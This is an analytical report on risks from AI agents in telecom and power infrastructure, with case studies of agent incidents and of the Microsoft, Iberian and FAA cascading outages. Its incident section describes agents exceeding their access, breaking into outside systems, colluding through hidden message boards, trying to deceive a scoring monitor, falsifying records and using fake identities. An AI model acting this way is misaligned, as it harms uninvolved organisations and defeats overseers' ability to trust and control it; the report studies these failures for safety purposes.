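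Rare harms are particularly easy to leave out, because even a long trial may not contain one. Suppose that putting a base station to sleep saves 10 euros of electricity a night. On one night in a thousand, it cuts off people who urgently need to call, and the operator would put the cost at 50,000 euros. The average cost is then 50 euros a night, five times the saving, so the station should stay on. But a 90-night trial has a 91 per cent chance of containing no such night (0.999 to the power of 90). In most trials, then, the agent would save 900 euros without cutting off any urgent calls. Adding the cost of such outages to its score would not help in those trials, because there would be none to count.

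Safety specialists also write targets this way. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator. Its measures of success are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and 10 per cent better equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. The assessment requires the system to detect failures reliably, but it has no entry for a missed failure that wrecks the generator, which is presumably the most feared outcome.

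Operators can impose hard limits instead of putting everything into the score, and the Australian guidance recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules. Such limits seem a good answer to harms that somebody has anticipated. Infrastructure engineers have anticipated a great many because they have investigated failures for decades, so they are better prepared for such harms than a company that gives an agent access to its email.

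However, a limit is only as reliable as the measurement used to check it. An operator might require its agent to keep coverage above a certain level, as measured by the reports that phones send. Phones without a signal can't report, so the agent could cut off a valley and stay within the limit. Whether this was misalignment in the narrow sense would again depend on what the agent knew. It would be if the agent had worked out that phones without a signal aren't counted and chose the base stations' sleep patterns accordingly.

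### Agents that share a network

One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, doubts that a single superintelligent AI is the right picture of the next five years. This expert expects more and more narrow agents with narrow goals, such as managing a power grid. This is one person's opinion, not a finding of the study, but it fits what telecom operators are building.

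Narrow agents can obstruct one another even when none of them is malfunctioning. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes two agents that manage queues of computing jobs. One finds queue A overloaded and moves jobs to queue B, then the other finds queue B overloaded and moves them back. Neither agent can determine whether the other's action was a decision or an error, and therefore whether to leave it alone.

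A mobile network could produce the same loop. An energy-saving agent switches off a quiet cell, and its users move to the neighbouring one. An agent responsible for download speeds detects that the neighbouring cell is becoming congested and switches the quiet cell back on. The load on the neighbouring cell falls, and the energy-saving agent switches the quiet cell off again. The two agents affect each other only through the load on the cells, without exchanging messages. Each decision would look reasonable to an engineer who read only one agent's log.

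Such a loop could disrupt service badly, but it would not normally be misalignment, because both agents did what their operator told them and neither knew that it was causing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts harm from interactions, where no single agent is at fault, into a separate category called structural risk. Stein considers the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical so far. Operators also have fairly ordinary remedies, such as giving one agent priority or making each agent wait before it reverses a change.

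Many agents run on the same few language models, and Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used one would reach every agent built on it. A single bad update could then cause failures in many places at once, including in critical infrastructure. Each agent would be misaligned individually, so operators could have the same problem on the same day even if they had never connected their networks.

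### Old equipment and divided ownership

CISA's guidance explains why AI developers have trouble preparing a system for a real plant. Many plants rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats, or on proprietary and one-off systems. Safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in the data, and some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down and is known only to experienced operators. Responsibility may be split among the owner, the company that made the AI system, the supplier of the control equipment and the contractor that connected them. If the contractor replaces a valve and nobody updates the drawings, the agent will be working from an outdated plan of the plant.

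Slow adoption makes this worse in one respect, because equipment stays in service long after its makers stop supporting it. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, expects many suppliers to drop support for older versions, and in POWER magazine he warns operators of a glut of unsupported software and firmware. He is concerned about AI agents breaking in from outside, but an agent deployed by an operator would have to work with the same unsupported devices.

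However, an unfamiliar situation leads most directly to a mistake, and infrastructure engineers handle mistakes better than other kinds of failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judges severe harm to be significantly less likely from AI mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering works well when there is no adversary.

Misalignment can arise because a proxy often matches the real goal in familiar conditions but diverges from it in unfamiliar ones. On an ordinary night, putting lightly used cells to sleep saves energy without disrupting service, so an agent that optimizes only for energy savings behaves exactly like one that also optimizes for service. Testing on ordinary nights therefore can't reveal the difference, which appears during an event such as a flood, when people may need those cells.

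Mark Bailey, an associate professor at the US National Intelligence University, gives a larger-scale example in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. He suggests that during an unprecedented heat wave, a grid's AI system might conclude that cutting off a region is the "optimal" choice, even if this sets off further failures. That decision would not necessarily be a sign of misalignment, because grid operators themselves cut off customers in an emergency to save the rest of the grid, and sometimes they are right to. An agent that did the same might be misaligned, mistaken or correct, and people who lost power could not tell which from the blackout alone.

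### Visible damage, uncertain causes

Pendleton and colleagues write that an AI failure at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power and water. They chose a mild failure for the bank, but a utility can't hide a blackout from the public. They also expect AI to replace human staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse course.

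Some changes are much harder to reverse than others. An antenna can tilt back within moments, and NBN Co's wireless agent automatically undoes a fix that fails, but a large transformer that has burned out may take many months to replace. Much of the equipment that would be hardest to replace also has protective relays and interlocks, simple devices that block dangerous actions regardless of the main controller's commands. These protections are the best objection to the idea that early alarming events might come from infrastructure, and they make a wrecked power station much less likely than a mobile cell that stays off. But relays often protect equipment by disconnecting it, so customers still lose power even though the transformer survives. That outage may be cheaper to repair than a burned-out transformer, but just as visible.

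People would therefore notice the harm quickly, but could be slow to learn the cause. Lee writes that after an incident, too many industrial organizations can't work out what happened, when or why, because they never collected the data. Agents would add more decisions to environments that people already struggle to monitor. The Australian guidance says errors become hard to trace when several agents each make part of a decision and leave fragmented logs.

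The break-in at Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events, and according to TM Forum the company used AI agents to reconstruct them within hours. Software incidents of this kind have so far done limited harm and left good evidence. A failure in an old substation, by contrast, could easily cause serious harm and alarm but leave too little evidence for anyone to recognize it as misalignment.

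Good evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, either. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how AI safety researchers largely saw the events of 2026 as a crisis of alignment, while cyber security practitioners largely saw companies that had failed to take basic precautions. Both can be right, since an agent may pursue an unintended goal using access that somebody failed to secure. A blackout would have more possible causes, including the weather, a worn-out relay and a contractor's wiring, and each company involved would have a reason to prefer one of them.

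To answer the four questions about misalignment, investigators would need the agent's instructions, the data it had read, and a record of every command that another system refused and what the agent tried next. They would also need to know that the agent had not edited these records. The Australian guidance recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

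## What have agents done in live systems so far?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents interrupted a cloud service, opened non-public files on a government health portal, broke into several companies and tried to slip malicious code into public software. Five cases are documented well enough to examine. One, at Amazon, happened during ordinary commercial work. In the others, an AI developer or a government institute was training or testing agents with some of the usual safeguards off. None involved a telecom network, a power grid or an industrial plant.

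METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 smaller incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. How much any incident shows about misalignment depends on the agent's instructions, what it could know, whether it knowingly broke a restriction, and what it did when blocked.

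### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers couldn't use the system for 13 hours. Four unnamed people gave this account to the Financial Times, as summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who would normally have needed a second person's approval for the change but didn't in this case.

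Amazon disputes this account. In a public reply, it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent, but Amazon calls the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false".

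Amazon's main defence is that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. Gizmodo replies that an agent made the error, even if a person could have. The access controls explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help against mistakes by both people and agents.

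Kiro's choice is hard to judge without seeing the engineers' instructions, and it is unclear whether Kiro had any information showing that customers were using the system. The agent did not work around any obstacle, since nothing blocked it. The most likely explanation is a malfunction, in which an agent with too much access picked a bad method for a legitimate job.

The case is still the closest parallel to what a telecom operator might face, because the agent had a routine task and permission to act. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to repair software. Restarting a group of base stations to clear a fault can be sensible too, but everyone they serve may lose signal during the restart.

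### A research question that led into a government server

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

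The known harm is small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access.

Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach,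 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The case matters more than its harm suggests because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. A human researcher who couldn't get data from one institute would also try another source, but wouldn't normally make that source's server run commands. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This counts as misalignment in the broad sense used here, since the agent competently pursued an answer in a way its developer didn't want.

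The narrower definition requires the agent to have known it was acting against its developer's intent. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to use only public data, or whether the agent recognized that the files were private. An agent skilled enough to find the weakness probably recognized it as a weakness, but this is inferred from its abilities, not from any record of its reasoning.

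### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much more is known about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. The researchers reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

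The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each problem, the agent gets a description of a weakness in a piece of software and must develop a working attack on it. A secret piece of data, the "flag", serves as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access beyond a shared store of software packages.

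Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in the package store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed, and got into its live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

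Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their problems. They thought they couldn't use it, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and according to Wijk and colleagues, that effort led hundreds of agents to break into another company. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check the agents were trying to evade.

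Hugging Face detected the break-in first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems.

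Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package store, and engineers investigating the crash found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by a different method and were back on the internet.

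This is the clearest case of misalignment of the five. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. When something blocked them, they looked for a way around it, sometimes for days. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned, though it says this happened "in an outlier scenario" that combined impossible problems, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents.

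OpenAI found that the agents discussed their attempts to deceive the scorer quite explicitly in their reasoning. Earlier coverage in Fortune (2026), from late July, was more lenient and suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, which fits badly with OpenAI's finding. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right that the agent meant no harm, but an agent can be misaligned without malice.

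The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They and OpenAI also seem to differ on whether records were falsified, which would matter in any investigation of an infrastructure failure. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records.

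### Security tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the six runs it found in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. In every run, Claude's task was to find a flag hidden on another machine, and its instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

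The three models involved behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs. In each it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
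- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.
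- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. This argument is convincing for the research model but much less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that in the runs that continued, the model assumed the real target was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model knew that it was attacking a real company and continued, for reasons that remain unclear. In the model's defence, its instructions had set no limit on where it could look for the flag.

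Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It knew the rule and would apparently have followed it if it had believed the internet was real, but it reached the convenient conclusion, on poor evidence, that it wasn't. Developers test infrastructure agents on realistic simulations, so an agent could make the same mistake with a live grid and see no reason to consider the effects on customers.

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had been able to reach had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone undetected for about three months.

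The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

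In the most serious episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

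On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped everything within about an hour. The team noticed it through general network security monitoring. Nobody had set up a system to monitor the agents as the test ran.

AISI describes the evidence as mixed and can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told the agent to avoid deception or to use the internet only for downloading tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. An agent that covers its tracks after being challenged has at least understood that somebody objects, though it might do the same in what it took for a game. The behaviour was misaligned in the broad sense,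 but whether it meets the narrower definition again depends on what the agent believed.

### A warning about goals, or about security?

The security failings in these cases were fairly ordinary. AWS let an agent change a live system without a second approval, and the Medicare portal carried out commands from a visitor with no account or password. Anthropic and its partner had not checked that the test machines were offline. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering someone had taken over part of its research infrastructure.

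OpenAI also found that it had trained its models to behave this way. During training, it asked one agent to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, although the site had no function for setting the time. The agent took administrator rights over the machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A security engineer might reasonably conclude that the models did what they had learned to do, and that the people in charge should have contained them.

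But a system that does what its training rewarded can still be misaligned. OpenAI wanted its models to solve problems by legitimate means, while its training rewarded them for appearing to have solved the problems. The passing score was a proxy objective, as energy saved is for an agent that manages base stations.

The security and alignment explanations can both be true, but if security were the whole problem, closing the gaps should have ended it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew of on 5 and 6 July, and agents had found new ones by 8 July. This is some of the best evidence that the models' goals were also part of the problem.

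However, OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. These are preliminary results from the company that sells the products, but they suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. An operator who buys a commercial agent would probably get one that behaves much better than those OpenAI's researchers first tested. Still, a large operator might run thousands of agents around the clock, and then even a rare failure would happen eventually.

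### No confirmed case in a telecom network

Telecom news coverage up to December 2026 contains no confirmed case of an AI agent disrupting a network. In November, TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* discussed how far operators could trust agents, but its example of an agent exceeding its limits was the Australian portal, not a telecom failure. Outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, Apple and others the same month, but none is a confirmed agent incident. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) set out to investigate possible explanations that included a coordinated attack and faster software changes. None of the well-known agent incidents happened in a power grid or an industrial plant either, but that is weaker evidence because private plant owners have little reason to publish such an event.

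What is known also depends on what AI companies choose to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

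The first alarming events came from software and security tests rather than infrastructure, and the clearest involved Hugging Face. These events still support one claim in the argument about infrastructure, that agents will pursue a proxy objective by means nobody intended. They also show that the consequences can reach organizations with no connection to the agent, since neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had given these agents any authority. Counting only the agents that utilities have installed may therefore understate the utilities' exposure.

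Still, the agents went where they expected to find answers. Hugging Face hosts datasets, and the Medicare portal holds figures on medical spending. A substation has little to offer an agent trying to pass a test, so trouble is more likely to come from an agent that an operator has put in charge of equipment. In the Hugging Face case, agents were most likely to leave their assigned task when they couldn't complete it. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. A telecom agent might also leave its task if it were told to keep every cell above a minimum speed during a storm and no permitted action could achieve that.

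## How does a local fault become a network-wide failure?

In a cascading failure, each lost component overloads or disables others. No known incident involving an AI agent has set off a cascade in a physical network, so the evidence on how cascades work comes from failures with other causes. Three large failures of this kind happened in 2025 and 2026: a blackout across Spain and Portugal, a day-long outage of Microsoft's office software, and a halt to all departing flights in the United States.

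### Three lines and the N-1 rule

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side from a group of power stations to a city. Each can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW), and the city needs 900 MW. Power divides equally among identical lines, so each carries 300 MW, three quarters of its rating, and an operator would see nothing wrong.

Then lightning strikes one line and a relay disconnects it. The city still draws 900 MW, so the other two lines now carry 450 MW each, 12.5 per cent above their rating. Over some minutes the wires heat up, stretch and sag, and unless somebody reduces the flow, one line eventually touches a tree and trips. The last line then has to carry all 900 MW, more than twice its rating, and its relay disconnects it almost immediately. The city loses power even though no line was overloaded before the lightning struck.

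Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. In the example, any two lines must be able to carry the whole flow, so the limit is 2 × 400 = 800 MW. At 900 MW the operator is breaking the rule even with all three lines working. With *n* identical lines, each with a rating of *R*, the limit is (*n* − 1) × *R*. This leaves a third of the total capacity unused with three lines and a tenth with ten. Lines in a real grid differ in length and rating and don't share the flow equally, so operators find the limit by simulating the loss of each component in turn.

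The rule protects against one failure at a time. If the city had been drawing 800 MW when the lightning struck, the two surviving lines would be running at their rating, and losing another would black out the city. With only two lines, the rule limits the city to 400 MW, so operators would have to repair the line, start power stations inside the city or cut off customers, usually within about half an hour.

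The protection also depends on failures being independent and on the simulation including every limit that matters. Microsoft's servers did not fail independently, and in Spain the limit that mattered was voltage, not the load on the lines.

### Microsoft's spare servers shared a defect

Microsoft 365 users reach their email and documents through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. On 12 November 2026 these gateways failed around the world, and email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations and went back to paper records.

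According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the platform, blamed a combination of three conditions. The oldest was a defect in a software fix that Microsoft began installing on its gateways in July. Under certain loads, too many tasks inside a server waited for a resource that only one could use at a time, and the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose extra processor cores run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested mostly on older machines and with different traffic. It installed the fix gradually over several weeks, a standard precaution, and nothing went wrong for more than three months.

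On 11 November, an unrelated problem took about 14 per cent of the gateway capacity out of service. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) attributes the loss to maintenance. If traffic stays the same, such a loss raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16 per cent, and Microsoft had enough spare capacity to absorb that. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched from an alternative set of gateways to the main set, which also handled email. Such switches are a routine way to keep services running when something breaks.

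About 15 hours later, demand in North America reached its daily peak and the first servers stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic management system redirected their requests to working servers, as designed. Those servers had the same defect, so the extra load disabled them too and their traffic moved on to others, as in the three-line example but on a much larger scale. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If users had kept sending the same number of requests, each remaining server would have faced about five times its normal load.

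Barriers between regions should have contained the Microsoft 365 failure, but a separate problem had disabled them, and the outage reached gateways worldwide in under two hours, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026). Restarting the servers didn't help at first, because all the waiting requests arrived at once and overloaded them again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change quickly were of little use because the faulty change was three months old. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction, restart them again and reconnect them. Teams recovered sooner because its traffic, unlike email, could go through other gateways.

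Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a defect or a supplier. Such failures can undo most of the benefit of having spares. If each of the three power lines is out of service on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more will be out together on about one day in 3,400, or once in nine years. If the lines' relays also share a software defect that disconnects all three on one day in a thousand, simultaneous failures become more than four times as frequent. Almost all the additional failures black out the whole city, and adding a fourth line with the same relays would not prevent them.

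### Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual report that October. It described a cascade driven by excessive voltage, a kind of blackout that European grid operators had not seen before.

High-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power. Power stations and other equipment counteract this by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work but affects the voltage. If the voltage still rises too far, a power station disconnects itself to avoid damage. It then stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output carry less, so the voltage rises further and more power stations disconnect.

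In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing rhythmically across a large area. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These were reasonable responses, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

A transformer serving generators near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Solar and wind plants elsewhere in southern and central Spain followed, and within about 20 seconds the grid had lost more than 2,000 MW of generation. The frequency fell, and automatic systems began cutting off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This is the standard defence against a falling frequency, but it also takes load off the lines, which raises the voltage. The links to France disconnected, and within 27 seconds of the transformer disconnecting,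 the Iberian grid had collapsed. Spain's transmission network was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

The lines had plenty of spare capacity, so a check of line capacity alone would have found no problem. The N-1 rule also covers voltage limits, but a simulation can test those only if it correctly models how power stations respond. A Spanish government committee found that several of the plants responsible for controlling voltage had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some other plants had disconnected too early. It also found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled fewer conventional plants to control voltage than on any earlier day that year. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants, while the plants' owners blamed Red Eléctrica's planning.

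### A router in Arkansas and flights across the United States

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures nationwide for four and a half hours. Radar and radio links had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire (2026).

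The trouble came from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the FAA's telecom network, was installing a device that connects old parts of the network to new ones. Most accounts call it a router. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the fullest account of the installation in testimony to the House of Representatives on 1 December, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician tried to install the device on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He came back on 13 November and again had difficulty. He didn't know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through", and that this flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line.

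The device was sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern network would ordinarily cope with that, but these attempts went to Cisco routers made in 2001, which the FAA should have replaced in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). A similar device that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier was also sending too much traffic. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites.

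Finding the faults took hours. TechRadar's *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours* reports that controllers first noticed the trouble at the Indianapolis centre, several states from El Dorado. Both primary and backup lines became unreliable at the affected centres, so switching to the backup might not fix the problem. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris had been doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon because his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on national air traffic, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

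AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports conflicting explanations from L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper division made the new device. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer for a software change. HPE says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, added that it wasn't a router and that L3Harris had unnecessarily switched on a multicasting feature, which sends the same message to many recipients.

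HPE also said that nobody had asked it for a software change, which seemed to contradict L3Harris. The likely explanation is that L3Harris asked Cisco, which made the old routers, as people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco's own review, which the Journal saw, found that L3Harris had put devices with the broadcasting feature at the edge of the network instead of at its centre, where they belonged, and had been slow to detect the problem.

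Each company blames something different, but their accounts mostly fit together. An unneeded feature was on, the device was in the wrong place, a faulty line disturbed its configuration, and the old routers couldn't handle the result. Bedford stressed the bad installation and the faulty line, while Duffy stressed the configuration. Which cause is stressed matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Technicians could still miss a faulty line after the Cisco routers got new software, and a line test would not protect the network from the next device that sends too many messages.

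WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* cites officials as saying that the technician was experienced and that L3Harris had connected the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. That record doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. If one installation in a hundred caused a flood, 68 in a row would still go without one about half the time (0.99 to the power of 68 is 0.50). The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so at that rate it could expect about 36 floods.

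### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Normal Accidents* (1984) attributes this to two properties: interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, with little slack to pause or find a substitute.

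Perrow expected "normal" accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By "normal" he meant built into the system, not frequent. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out an odd combination of failures. In a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple, a failure spreads fast along a path that engineers can foresee.

Microsoft's outage fits Perrow's theory best. The missing capacity and the switch of Teams traffic were each harmless alone, the defect had caused no trouble for three months, and Microsoft's tests had not covered the combination. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. In this outage, the mechanism that protects users by redirecting traffic away from failed servers spread the failure.

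The FAA's failure fits Perrow's theory less well. The network had the complexity the theory requires, since a line fault in Arkansas showed up as radio trouble in Indianapolis. But a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had already disrupted air traffic in November 2009, and an FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers failed during that disruption. It is hard to call an accident unforeseeable when a similar one has happened on the same network, or when the first attempt at the installation failed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow's theory covers only a small class of accidents and that most disasters come from ordinary management failures, such as ignoring warnings. The FAA case supports Hopkins at least as much as Perrow.

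Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but relatively simple. The 27 seconds in Spain clearly show the tight coupling, but the simplicity is more debatable. Remedies for oscillation and falling frequency both made the high voltage worse, which is the kind of interaction Perrow meant by complexity. Yet engineers understood high voltage well, and Red Eléctrica had proposed new rules for controlling it years earlier, which the regulator approved only after the blackout.

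Almost any accident looks complex once investigators have traced it in enough detail, which is a weakness of the theory. Tight coupling is easier to measure than complexity and, on this evidence, more useful. It can also be assessed separately for a network and for whatever depends on it. The FAA's telecom network was coupled tightly enough for problems to spread across the country, but the FAA could keep aircraft on the ground while technicians looked for the cause. Microsoft's undelivered emails waited in queues, and the company found that none were lost. A power grid can't queue a city's demand, so a similar fault there leaves much less time to act. An agent that changes settings within seconds could shorten that time further.

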